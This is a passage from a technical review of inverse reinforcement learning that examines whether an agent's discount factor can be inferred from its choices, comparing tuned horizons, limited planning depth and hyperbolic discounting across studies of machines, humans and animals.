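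The same method can also attribute differences in behaviour to something other than patience. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) assumes that a person giving demonstrations to a robot has the same reward before and after the robot directs their attention to features they may have overlooked. It attributes the change in behaviour to how closely the person's choices follow each feature. The shared reward is easier to defend in this case because the demonstrations come from the same person, minutes or hours apart, rather than from different hospitals.

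Watching one agent in several environments also helps to infer γ, because each new environment adds equations without adding another discount factor. In the previous section, for example, choices at three delays were enough to determine γ. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Amin and Singh proposed changing the environment to recover the reward, for instance by rearranging a maze and watching the same agent again. They found that a few environments can remove the ambiguity that the choice of environment creates, provided the experimenter is free to design them. The observer still has to assume that the agent understands each new maze and that its tastes have not changed.

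### Estimating both from one agent

Some researchers try to estimate the reward and γ together from one agent in one environment. Giwa and Lee (2021), in *Estimation of Discount Factor in a Model-Based Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework*, assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of each state, and that the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its discounted reward. Their algorithm starts from random values and adjusts the weights and γ in small steps to make the observed paths more probable. It raises γ if more of the reward on the observed paths comes late than the model predicts, and lowers γ if less does.

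This worked well on simulated data. In a grid of 25 squares, the estimates of γ were generally within 0.02 of the true value when few squares had rewards, and within 0.03 when many did. In one case with a true γ of 0.8, the estimate improved from 0.79 to 0.80 as the number of paths increased from 150 to 240. Giwa and Lee were trying to match the agent's own γ, unlike Xu and colleagues, who tune γ as a setting of the learner.

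These results don't contradict the theorem that γ cannot be inferred from choices alone, because Giwa and Lee add assumptions. The algorithm is given the transition probabilities and the features, and the weights stay the same throughout an episode of known length. The same feature therefore appears at different delays, and its weight can't change to compensate for a wrong γ. The simulated agents' rewards had the assumed form or were close to it, but real agents' rewards may not be.

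The model also makes choices noisier as the episode goes on, because it discounts every reward back to the start of the path, which shrinks later differences in value. With γ = 0.8, an otherwise identical decision has only 11% as much effect on the log odds after ten steps. Under the soft rule used in the rest of this literature, the agent would choose as reliably at step ten as at the start. Under this model, a person who gets tired and careless towards the end of a task might therefore appear to discount heavily.

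Zheng (2023), in *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, corrected several small errors in Giwa and Lee's formulation, including in how it calculated the gradients that guide the search. Zheng also found that the likelihood is neither convex nor concave, so a search that always moves uphill may stop at a local peak, and different starting values can give different estimates. Zheng applied the corrected method to wild vervet monkeys choosing between feeding platforms. The estimates suggested that monkeys foraging alone were farsighted and cared only about their preferred food, while monkeys in competition valued the future differently depending on their social rank. These estimates could not be checked against a true γ, as they could in the simulations.

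## The case for treating the discount factor as a setting of the learner

Xu and colleagues argue that an IRL algorithm should use whichever discount factor γ best reproduces the expert's behaviour, even if the analyst knows that the expert's own γ is different. The discount factor is then like the learning rate of a neural network, which engineers tune for performance.

### Planning with an unreliable model

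The idea comes from work on the forward problem, where the program knows its reward function. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studied programs that estimate the transition probabilities from a limited sample and then plan as if those estimates were exact. The task's own γ determines a policy's score, but the program may plan with a lower γ.

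Planning with a lower γ limits the effect of estimation errors. Suppose an action leads either to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever or to one that never gives any, and the program's estimate of the chance of reaching the rewarding state is wrong by 0.1. This error changes the action's estimated value by 9.9 at γ = 0.99, but by only 0.1 at γ = 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues explain the benefit by counting policies, since a program with more policies to choose from can more easily pick one that fits the noise in its sample. They hold the reward function fixed and count the policies that could be optimal under some set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 there is only one (ties aside), because the program just takes the largest immediate reward. The number never falls as γ rises, because delays in the transitions can make a program with a higher γ choose as one with a lower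 γ would. For example, a program with γ = 0.9 and an 89% chance of staying put at each step makes the same choices as one with γ = 0.5 and no such delays. In a problem with ten states and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies could be optimal when γ is close to 1, provided that some states offer better rewards than others.

They then tested 1,000 random problems of this size with a true γ of 0.99. On average, the best γ for planning was well below 0.99, and it rose as the sample grew from 5 to 50 short trajectories. A shorter horizon improved the policy only because the estimates were poor. With an accurate model, it can reduce computing time but can't produce a better policy. *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* examines how the loss from a shorter horizon depends on the problem's rewards and transitions.

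### A bound for learned rewards

Xu and colleagues extend this argument to IRL, where the reward is unknown too. Their expert always takes the best action for its reward function and its discount factor γ₀. The learner sees N of the expert's state-action pairs, fits a reward using its own discount factor γ̂, and follows the best policy for that reward and γ̂. Their Theorem 4.1 gives a limit on how much value the learner loses compared with the expert, judged by the expert's reward and γ₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss is at most

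2R_max/(1−γ̂)² × √[log(|S||Π|/2δ) / 2N] + R_max × [1/(1−γ₀) − 1/(1−γ̂)]

Here R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ̂.

The first term is meant to capture the loss from having little data, and it shrinks as N grows and rises steeply with γ̂. The second is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, and it equals the gap between the expert's horizon and the learner's. With γ₀ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, it falls from 99 at γ̂ = 0 to 50 at γ̂ = 0.98 and 0 at γ̂ = 0.99. The total can therefore be smallest at a γ̂ below γ₀, and the best γ̂ rises with the amount of data.

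### Counting policies when the reward can vary

Xu and colleagues argue that |Π| also grows with γ̂, starting from a single policy at γ̂ = 0, but this step fails because they consider only one reward function in their proof. They allow every reward function that has one best immediate action in each state. Each has a single optimal policy at γ̂ = 0, but others in the class make other policies optimal.

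The class includes the rewards described earlier that give 1 for a chosen action in each state and 0 for the rest, so for every policy it contains a reward that makes that policy optimal at every γ. In a grid of 100 squares with nine actions in each, |Π| is therefore 9¹⁰⁰ whatever γ̂ is. Jiang and colleagues had noted in 2015 that if the reward could vary along with the transitions, every policy could be optimal at every γ.

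The trade-off in the formula survives, because the first term still contains (1−γ̂)². If all 9¹⁰⁰ policies count at every γ̂, with γ₀ = 0.99, R_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| State-action pairs observed | γ̂ with the lowest bound | Bound on the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 99.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 98.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.87 | 96.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 88.3 |

No policy can lose more than 100 in this problem, so even a million observations of a 100-square grid guarantee very little.

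The proof also has a more basic gap. Its first term limits the error from including actions in the estimated policy that the expert never takes. But this expert always takes the same action in a given state, and the estimate contains only actions the expert took and leaves unvisited states blank. That error is therefore zero for every γ̂. The bound doesn't measure the learner's real difficulty, which is guessing what the expert would do in the blank states.

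The second term measures how much performance is lost by planning with the true reward over the wrong horizon, but an IRL learner fits its own reward and can adjust it to compensate. So the theorem doesn't show that long horizons cause overfitting in IRL. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats imitating the expert as the goal, and in favourable settings it proves error bounds that don't depend on the horizon.

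### What the experiments found

The experiments are better evidence. Xu and colleagues used two gridworlds, where only four or six goal squares give a reward, and two "objectworlds", where the reward depends on coloured objects. The expert's γ was 0.99. They generated ten environments for each task and drew 20 candidate values of γ̂. They chose among the candidates by cross-validation, fitting a reward to 80% of the expert's state-action pairs for each candidate and keeping the candidate that best predicted the expert's actions in the remaining 20%. They measured error by counting the states in which the learner's action differed from the expert's.

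With a version of Ng and Russell's linear-programming method, the selected γ̂ produced fewer errors than the true value of 0.99 in all four tasks. It did almost as well as a γ̂ chosen using the expert's action in every state. A maximum-entropy method, which used a fixed number of steps instead of a discount factor, also did best with a horizon shorter than the true 20 steps.

These results have two limitations. All the candidates were below 0.99, so the search could not have selected a value above the expert's, although the comparison with 0.99 is still informative. In the maximum-entropy experiments, the total number of demonstrated states was fixed, so a horizon of five steps came with four times as many starting points as a horizon of twenty. Better coverage of the grid may explain part of the advantage of shorter horizons.

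As the amount of data increased, the best γ̂ first fell sharply and then gradually rose. The formula predicts only the rise. Xu and colleagues suggest that with very little data, a high γ̂ helps the learner extend what it has seen to nearby unvisited states. With a moderate amount, they suggest, avoiding overfitting matters more, and with plenty of data overfitting is less of a problem.

The number of available policies can't explain this pattern for the linear-programming method, which fits one reward per state. For any function V, an agent with the reward r(s) = V(s) − γ̂ max E[V(s′)], where the maximum is over actions, has V as its value function and chooses the action with the highest expected V at the next state. This holds for every γ̂ strictly between 0 and 1, so the same policies are available at all of them, unless the method's limits on the size of rewards exclude some. More likely,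 γ̂ affects which of the many suitable rewards the algorithm selects, and therefore what it predicts in unvisited states.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* warns that lowering γ is not feasible for long tasks with sparse rewards, but this warning concerns programs whose rewards are given. The gridworld results are compatible with it because an IRL learner can place rewards along the way to a distant goal and so still reach it with a low γ̂.

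### Ten steps ahead in Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2023) ran a much larger test on route choice in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*. They learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips on a road network with 200 million states, where each state is a road segment and each action is a turn. Their largest reward model, with 360 million parameters, increased the share of routes predicted exactly by 15.9% for cars and 24.1% for two-wheelers such as mopeds, compared with a baseline that combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties.

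Their method has a horizon, H. For the first H steps, the model applies the soft rule to all possible paths. After that, it follows the single best path to the destination, which a standard shortest-path algorithm can find with little computation. An infinite H gives maximum-entropy IRL. In tests in nine metropolitan areas, H = 10 was the most accurate setting and trained 70% faster than maximum-entropy IRL. The average car trip had about 100 road segments, so ten steps covered about a tenth of it.

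The gain in accuracy was small. With the largest reward model, the method predicted 50.3% of car routes exactly, compared with 50.1% for maximum-entropy IRL. Its leads over the next-best methods were not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers). A ten-step horizon therefore predicted at least as well as an infinite one, but may not have predicted better. The reward model mattered much more, since the same method predicted only 45.5% of car routes with a simple linear reward.

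With H = 10, drivers in the model still take account of delays more than ten segments away. The model uses no discounting, so a delay 80 segments away counts as much as one on the next street. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may plan by considering all the nearby paths and approximating the rest.

### Why a tuned γ does not measure patience

A γ̂ chosen by cross-validation depends on the data and the model as well as on the agent. In the gridworlds and objectworlds, the expert's γ was always 0.99, but the selected γ̂ changed with the number of observations. Two researchers with different numbers of observations of the same expert could therefore report different values, and neither would estimate the expert's patience.

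More data won't necessarily solve this. In the forward problem, the best γ for planning should approach the task's own γ as the estimates improve, because the program is given the reward. But in IRL, the learned reward can compensate for a wrong γ̂. With plentiful data, the linear-programming method made few errors even when γ̂ was low and the expert's horizon was long.

The best choice of γ̂ can also depend on the rest of the algorithm. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) shows that, for several methods of learning values from experience, lowering γ is equivalent to adding a penalty term to the quantity that the method minimises. An analyst whose algorithm already has a similar penalty may gain less from a low γ̂, so cross-validation could select a higher value for the same agent. Cross-validation can also be biased. Jiang and colleagues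 warn that, in forward planning, a myopic policy may look good on a small validation set because a model estimated from few observations can be less random than the real world.

The Google Maps model shows how a fitted parameter can correct for a fault in the data. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which cancelled the error but presumably did not reflect a preference for the gate among drivers. Similarly, a low γ̂ may compensate for a shortage of data even when the agent is patient.

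### When prediction is enough

Supporters of tuning can reply that many users don't need to know how patient the agent is. Someone asking for directions wants a route that experienced drivers would take and doesn't care which γ was used to find it. Tuning γ̂ suits what Rawat calls the "control culture" of engineers rather than the "inference culture" of economists. It also has an advantage over fixing γ by convention, since the analyst can check the resulting predictions against choices held back from the fit.

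That check is useful only if those choices resemble the ones the analyst wants to predict. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so there were no large past cuts to test a prediction against. Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated buyers' preferences and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could make most citizens better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Whether people would be better off depends on what they value, including how they weigh a car's price now against its later benefits and costs, and a γ̂ tuned to predict their purchases under the old tax can't establish that.

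## The case that short-sighted behaviour reflects limited planning

A car buyer who ignores petrol costs may care little about the future, or may never have worked out what the petrol will cost. Some researchers explain short-sighted behaviour in the second way, arguing that many agents want later rewards but don't look far enough ahead to take them into account. An observer who explained these agents' choices with a low discount factor γ would misjudge what they want. The distinction also matters for helping such agents. A label showing a car's lifetime fuel costs could change the mind of a buyer who hadn't done the sum, but probably not of one who had done it and didn't care.

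### Truncation and discounting

Discounting reduces the weight of a reward smoothly as the delay grows, but never to zero. A planner with a fixed depth gives full weight to rewards within that depth and none to later ones. The table shows how large a later reward must be before an agent prefers it to a reward of 1 now, both for an agent with γ = 0.5 and for one that does not discount but looks only four steps ahead.

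| Steps until the later reward | γ = 0.5 | Planning depth of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 2 | More than 1 |
| 4 | More than 16 | More than 1 |
| 5 | More than 32 | No reward is large enough |
| 10 | More than 1,024 | No reward is large enough |

Varying the delay alone may still not distinguish the two agents. If the later reward is always 20, both will wait up to four steps for it and neither will wait five. The observer also has to vary the size of the reward.

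Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, prove that no discount factor can reproduce a cut-off exactly. For any γ between 0 and 1, γᵗ is above zero at every delay t, so no multiple of it can drop to zero after a certain step. An agent can also discount rewards before the cut-off and ignore later ones.

### Values learned from experience

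The test based on reward size assumes that the planner treats everything beyond the cut-off as worthless. But suppose the depth-four planner has often waited five steps for a reward of 20. It may have learned that the position it reaches at step four is worth about 20, even though its plans stop there. If it adds this estimate to its plan, it will wait for the reward like an agent that plans all five steps.

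*Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016) describes artificial systems that simulate the environment to some depth and then use habitual values, learned from the returns on past choices, in place of further simulation.

Planning depth affects behaviour only when these learned values are wrong. If they are exactly right, adding four steps of rewards to the value of the position reached gives the same total as planning to the end, because this is the Bellman equation applied four times.

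An observer can make an agent's learned reward estimates wrong by announcing a change that the agent has not yet experienced. Suppose the agent can take a reward of 1 now or wait five steps for a reward of 20, and the observer announces that the 20 has dropped to 0.5. An agent that plans five steps ahead will take the 1 immediately, but one that plans only four steps ahead will keep waiting until experience lowers its estimate.

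### Giving up after a large loss

In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested how 46 volunteers plan. Participants moved between six positions on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move gained or lost money, and a round lasted two to eight moves. The largest gain was 140 pence, and the largest loss was 70, 100 or 140 pence depending on the participant's group. Before the main task, participants practised until they could reach a target position in nine out of ten attempts, so they knew where each button led.

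Participants in a study by Huys and colleagues received their winnings at the end of the session, so impatience for money gave them no reason to favour early gains. Even so, a model that considered every sequence of moves to the end predicted only 77% of their choices. The fit improved when the researchers let the modelled search stop at each step with a fixed probability.

On average, this random stopping gives the same weights as discounting. At the jackpot fork, where an agent can take 10 now or 200 four steps later, an agent that stops with probability 0.5 at each step gets as far as the jackpot 6.25% of the time, so the jackpot's average value is 12.5, as it is for an agent with γ = 0.5. But an agent that stops at random and otherwise chooses the best option it has found will turn right only 6.25% of the time, even if the jackpot is 20,000, whereas the discounter will always turn right.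 Huys and colleagues used the averaged weights to keep the calculation manageable, so their fit can't separate these two possibilities. The argument for limited planning in this task therefore depends on the payment at the end.

The model improved again when it allowed search to stop with a different probability after a large loss. Huys and colleagues call stopping at a large loss *pruning*, because it cuts off a whole branch of the tree of possible moves. For 40 of the 46 participants, the estimated probability of stopping was higher after a large loss than after other moves. In the group with losses of 140, pruning cost nothing, because an equally good route always avoided the loss. In the other two groups it cost participants money, but they pruned about as much, so Huys and colleagues consider pruning a reflex.

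Another explanation is that people particularly dislike losses. Ignoring a gain of 140 behind a loss of 100 has the same effect on the total as treating the loss as 240. Huys and colleagues fitted models that allowed for this. They found that participants gave losses about 1.4 times as much weight as equal gains, but that including pruning still improved the fit.

A single γ can't describe this behaviour well. Suppose someone stops searching with probability 0.2 after most moves and 0.5 after a large loss. A gain of 140 one step later counts as 112 in the first case and 70 in the second, so this person will look much less patient if the route to a reward begins with a large loss.

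Participants also learned to like certain positions. One move cost 20 pence but led to a position from which they could gain 140 pence on the next move. They made this move about 90% of the time when they had at least two moves left. With only one move left, the move could bring no later gain and the alternative paid 20 pence, but they still made it about 40% of the time, so learned values affected their choices directly. However, using those values to fill in the unexplored part of the tree did not improve the model, so this experiment does not support the combination that Keramati and colleagues describe.

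### Time pressure, expertise and task demands

Keramati and colleagues found evidence for that combination in a task with three stages of choice. Kim and colleagues recount that a mixture of strategies with different planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single strategy did, and that time pressure could make planning shallower. A shorter deadline seems unlikely to make someone care less about later rewards, so the effect of time pressure is hard to explain with a fixed γ. But a shorter deadline could also make choices noisier.

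Van Opheusden and colleagues reported in 2023 that people plan further ahead as they become more expert at a version of four-in-a-row played on a 4-by-9 board. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (2025) puts the number of unfinished positions in this game at about 1.2 × 10¹⁶. Van Opheusden and colleagues' model of a player builds a tree of possible moves, and one parameter controls when the search stops. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2026) uses the average search length estimated from players with hours of experience, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

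Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, add that this increase levels off at about the depth that classical studies found for top chess players, who looked between 3.6 and 5.4 moves ahead on average. Another study estimated 13.8 moves for grandmasters, so even the depth of expert planning is uncertain.

Eluchans and colleagues also tested whether people adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. Participants had 60 seconds to trace a path on their phones that collected every "gem" in a grid without visiting any point twice. They could solve some of the 90 problems by always going to the nearest gem. In others, that strategy led to a dead end, and participants had to plan for up to eight gems at once. Eluchans and colleagues recruited 160 people and analysed data from the 65 who tried at least 80 problems.

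The researchers compared each participant's path, up to the point where the participant first turned back, with the paths of eight simulated planners. These planners looked between one and eight gems ahead and always took the shortest route they found. At each level of difficulty, the planner that most often fitted best was the one that looked only as far ahead as the problem required. A planner that adapted its depth this way also described the choices better than any planner with a fixed depth. If people adapt like this, an observer who estimates someone's horizon from easy problems will underestimate how far ahead they can look.

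This result is weaker when the planners are allowed to make mistakes. Eluchans and colleagues tried planners that sometimes moved at random, which fitted the data better. Among these planners, the adaptive version was no better than one that always looked eight gems ahead. The best-fitting amount of randomness also rose with the depth the problem required. Participants may therefore have adjusted their depth, or they may have planned as far as they could every time and made more mistakes on hard problems.

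The simulated planners may also have had a different goal from the people. Of seven possible predictors of which points people pass through on their way to the gems, the worst was being on the shortest path and the best was being well connected to other well-connected points. People may have been keeping their options open, in which case some choices that look like shallow planning could reflect a different goal.

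### Inferring a computation budget

*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) presents a way to infer an agent's goals and planning limits together from its behaviour. The agent is modelled as running a planning algorithm whose answer improves with each round of computation. A hidden variable, the inference budget, sets how many rounds the agent runs before it acts. An observer looks for the goal and budget that together best explain the agent's choices.

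The usual alternative is the soft rule, which adds the same amount of noise to every decision. Suppose two puzzles each offer two moves, and the better move is worth 2 more than the other. This advantage appears after one step in the first puzzle and after six in the second. Under the soft rule with σ = 1, an agent that plans to the end finds the better move 88% of the time in both puzzles. An agent with the same noise that can look only three steps ahead finds it 88% of the time in the first and 50% in the second. Errors that increase with the amount of computation required are therefore evidence of a limited budget.

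Jacob and colleagues tested the model on inferring people's destinations from their routes, inferring what speakers meant from what they said, and predicting moves in human chess games. The model did at least as well as the soft rule in all three. The inferred budgets also correlated with measures of players' skill, their partners' skill and the difficulty of the task. This suggests that the budget reflects both the person and the problem, although a correlation with skill does not show that the method recovers the right goal.

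Other methods give each person a single planning depth, or use one depth for everybody, as the ten-step route model in Google Maps does. Kim and colleagues point out that a person's depth can also change from moment to moment.

### One reward and several depths

Kim and colleagues' method extends adversarial IRL, in which one network learns a reward by trying to distinguish a person's actions from a program's. For each participant it works as follows:

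1. Several programs learn to act, each with its own planning depth but all with the same learned reward. A program with a depth of five learns from the rewards over five steps and uses a learned estimate for everything after that.
2. The reward network compares the participant's actions with an equal mixture of the programs' actions. The reward and the programs improve in turn.
3. Kim and colleagues then freeze the reward and the programs, and train another small network, the *router*. It looks at the current situation and gives each depth a probability, chosen to make the participant's actions as likely as possible.

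They applied this to two computer tasks. In the first, 52 participants had 30 seconds per round to cross a series of roads. They earned points for progress and speed, and lost 100 to 1,000 points if a car hit them. The programs planned 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead. In the second, 47 participants in an earlier study by Lee and colleagues drove on a three-lane highway, where points increased with the square of their speed. Here the programs planned 12, 16, 20 or 24 steps ahead, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

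Kim and colleagues then tested the models on episodes they had held back from training. The table shows how often each model's most probable action was the one the participant took:

| Model | Pedestrian | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 0.549 | 0.629 |
| One fixed depth | 0.610 | 0.654 |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within each episode | 0.617 | 0.675 |
| Depth chosen by situation (Kim and colleagues' method) | 0.647 | 0.718 |
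| Copying actions without learning a reward | 0.689 | 0.794 |

Kim and colleagues' method also came closer to matching how often pedestrians stood still. It waited 4.9 percentage points less often than the participants did, compared with 15.5 points less often for standard adversarial IRL.

In the pedestrian task, most of the gain in accuracy came from using a single short depth, and choosing the depth by situation added 0.030. On the highway, part of the gain came from combining several programs. In one training run, the best single depth had an accuracy of 0.651, an equal mixture of all four had 0.688, and the router raised this to 0.720.

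In the highway test episodes, participants pressed nothing on 79% of the steps, so a program that always predicted "nothing" would have been more accurate than any of the reward-learning models. An accuracy of 0.718 is therefore not strong evidence that people plan in the way the model assumes. The method can still be useful, because its purpose is to recover a reward as well as to predict actions.

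These results also do not show that truncation explains behaviour better than discounting. All the programs that learned from rewards used γ = 0.99, so Kim and colleagues did not test whether standard adversarial IRL with a lower γ would have predicted the choices equally well.

### What the inferred depth measures

On the highway, the programs with greater depth braked more and crashed less. In one training run, the crash rate fell from 87% at a depth of 12 to 78% at a depth of 24.

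However, depth in this model is not quite the same as the number of steps a person considers, so Kim and colleagues call the inferred depth a proxy for foresight. Each program relies on a learned estimate beyond its cut-off. If those estimates were perfect, depth would not affect what the programs learn on average. Depth matters because each program learns its estimates from a limited number of simulated episodes.

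Pedestrians also appeared to plan less far ahead when a car was close, while drivers appeared to plan further ahead. In both tasks, the change in planning depth tended to be larger among people who scored higher on a questionnaire about acting without thinking. After Kim and colleagues controlled for task scores, the correlation between questionnaire score and change in depth was 0.42 in the highway task (p = 0.003) and −0.25 in the pedestrian task (p = 0.08), where the negative sign means that higher scorers' depth tended to drop more.

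The highway measure was poorly reproducible. When Kim and colleagues retrained the model on the same data, participants' depth changes correlated between runs at only 0.17 to 0.28, depending on how long they trained the router. Two runs could therefore give substantially different rankings of which drivers changed their depth most. Averaging three runs, as Kim and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In the pedestrian task, the corresponding correlation was 0.53 for the router they used.

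Another finding depended on how long the router was trained. Planning depth varied less in pedestrians with higher anxiety scores (correlation −0.30, p = 0.03). But the correlation was −0.08 (p = 0.57) with a router that stopped training earlier and predicted the test episodes better. Simulations also showed that a correlation of the reported size could arise from differences in how often people used each depth, even if they never adjusted their depth to the situation.

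Both groups of participants also took delay-discounting tests. The pedestrians made 20 choices between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount later. Kim and colleagues report how inferred depth relates to anxiety and impulsivity, but not to these discounting scores. That comparison would help show whether their measure captures something other than patience. But even a correlation of zero would be ambiguous, because the road tasks involve planning over seconds and people may treat longer delays differently.

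### Whether depth is easier to infer than γ

One objection is that planning depth is no easier to identify than γ if the observer doesn't know the reward. The reward σ log π(a|s), which fits a policy π at every γ, also fits it at every planning depth, because it makes every state worth 0 and looking further ahead then changes nothing. No amount of data can therefore determine the depth.

The observer can make progress by changing the situation. Suppose three agents all go left at the jackpot fork. The first has γ = 0.4, the second doesn't discount but plans only three steps ahead, and the third has no interest in the jackpot at all. Changing the jackpot's size and delay separates them:

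| Agent | 200 after four steps | 20,000 after four steps | 200 after three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.4 | Left | Right | Right |
| Planning depth of three | Left | Left | Right |
| No interest in the jackpot | Left | Left | Left |

This works because the observer knows how the jackpot changed and assumes that each agent has a fixed depth and no learned values beyond it. The experiments on people suggest that both assumptions may be false. Depth can vary with losses, deadlines and the problem itself, and an observer who allows for all of this has to estimate many more unknowns than a single γ.

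The laboratory evidence for limited planning is strong because experimenters like Huys and colleagues set the rewards themselves and made sure that participants knew the map. Kim and colleagues had less information about participants' rewards. They restricted the reward by using a very small network and adding fixed rewards or penalties for some outcomes, such as collisions, but they do not claim to have identified participants' true rewards. They also acknowledge that choice noise could look like a change in planning depth if it varied only near vehicles. Their simulations recovered the ranking of participants' depth changes well, with a correlation of 0.90 in the pedestrian task, but assumed that the programs for each depth were correct.

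Kim and colleagues suggest testing the method by changing how far ahead the same person can plan, for example with time pressure. An experimenter could also do some of the planning for the participant. At the jackpot fork, this could mean telling the agent that the right-hand branch leads to 200. An agent that had looked only three steps ahead should then change its choice, but an agent with γ = 0.4 that had already found the jackpot and decided it was too far away should not.

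## The case that no single discount factor describes an agent

An agent that works out all the consequences of its actions may still change its mind as a reward gets closer. In a 1981 example from the economist Richard Thaler, some people prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, yet most would prefer two apples in a year and a day to one in a year. Under a single discount factor γ, an extra day of waiting multiplies a reward's value by γ, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. So if apples are equally welcome on all these days, no γ fits someone who makes both choices.

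### Hyperbolic discounting and present bias

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1+kt), where a higher k means more impatience. The psychologist George Ainslie argued in 1975 that such curves could explain impulsive behaviour, and James Mazur fitted the formula to pigeons' choices in 1987.

Suppose k = 1 per day. A reward of 50 today is worth 50, and 100 in two days is worth 100/3, or 33.3, so the agent takes the 50. If both rewards are ten days further away, the 50 is worth 50/11, or 4.5, and the 100 is worth 100/13, or 7.7. The agent now plans to wait for the 100, but ten days later it will take the 50. An analyst who measured this agent's γ would get 0.58 per day over the next two days and 0.92 between days ten and twelve.

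Present bias is a simpler way to produce reversals. Tsubota (2021), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, traces the study of such preferences to Strotz (1955) and the present-bias model to Phelps and Pollak (1968) and Laibson (1997). The agent discounts exponentially but also multiplies everything that is not immediate by a factor b between 0 and 1:

r₀ + bγr₁ + bγ²r₂ + bγ³r₃ + …

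Economists usually write β for b and δ for γ. With b = 0.5 and γ = 0.95 per day, a reward of 100 in two days is worth about 45 now, so the agent takes 50 today instead. When both rewards are in the future, b reduces them equally and the agent prefers the 100.

The two models differ in when the agent changes its mind. If the larger reward is 75 instead of 100, the hyperbolic agent starts to prefer the 50 once the 50 is less than three days away, while the present-biased agent prefers the 75 until the day the 50 becomes available.

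Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes preference reversals, a result for which Skalse and Abate cite Strotz, among others. Even a fixed planning depth can cause them, because a distant reward starts to count once it falls within that depth.

A reversal does not prove that someone discounts in one of these ways, though. Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov point out in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that changing tastes can also explain Thaler's example, because someone who is hungry today may value today's apple more.

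### An average of many discount factors

An agent can also discount hyperbolically because it combines several exponential discounters. Suppose an agent averages the valuations of two, with γ = 0.3 and γ = 0.9 per day. It values a reward of 100 in two days at 45, so it takes 50 today instead. If both rewards are delayed by ten more days, it values the 50 at 8.7 and the 100 at 14.1, so it now prefers the 100. Its preference reverses because the discounter with γ = 0.3 now values both rewards at almost zero, so the average depends almost entirely on the one with γ = 0.9.

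With the right mixture, the average is exactly a hyperbola. Write each discounter's weight as e^(−λt), where λ is its discount rate and γ = e^(−λ), and let the rates follow an exponential distribution with mean k. The average weight at delay t is then

∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k) e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1+kt)

with the integral running over all rates from 0 upwards. Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, built a learning model on this idea. Their agent consists of many "micro-agents", each with its own γ and its own estimates of value, and its overall behaviour shows hyperbolic discounting.

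Some evidence for such a mixture comes from dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between neurons. Brief rises in dopamine seem to signal reward prediction error, the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it now gets or expects. A cue that predicts a reward should therefore cause a smaller rise when the reward is further off, and the rate of decline with delay gives a discount factor. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, the time horizon (how far ahead rewards still affect the signal) differs between parts of the striatum, a brain region that receives dopamine signals. The signals were slowest in the ventral (lower) part and fastest in the dorsolateral (upper outer) part.

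Two 2025 papers in *Nature* found similar variety among individual dopamine neurons in mice. Masset and colleagues found that neurons differed in how steeply they discounted, and that a neuron's discount factor in one task correlated with its discount factor in another, so the discount factor may be a lasting property of the cell. Sousa and colleagues found that neurons also differed in how they responded to the size of a reward. They used less than half a second of neural activity after a cue to reconstruct a map of how much reward was likely to come and when.

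*Striatal Gradient in Value-Decay Explains Regional Differences in Dopamine Patterns* (Kato and Morita, 2025) shows that a model in which learned values fade at different rates can also account for the regional differences. A region where values fade quickly might then appear to have a low discount factor. A range of discount factors across neurons also does not imply hyperbolic choices, since an animal could rely on different neurons for different decisions instead of averaging them.

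A hyperbolic curve does not always lead to reversals either. Suppose an agent cares equally about rewards at all times but thinks the opportunity may disappear at an unknown rate λ. If its beliefs about λ follow the distribution above, its weights are again 1/(1+kt). But if the opportunity is still there after ten days, the agent has learned that the risk is probably low. With k = 1, it now gives a reward two days away a weight of 11/13 instead of 1/3, so it waits for the 100 as planned.

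Pooling data from different people can mislead an analyst in a similar way. If half of a group has γ = 0.3 and half has γ = 0.9, the group's average valuations will look hyperbolic, even though no individual's preferences ever reverse. To detect reversals, the analyst has to track each person's choices as the rewards get closer.

### Plans that the agent will not keep

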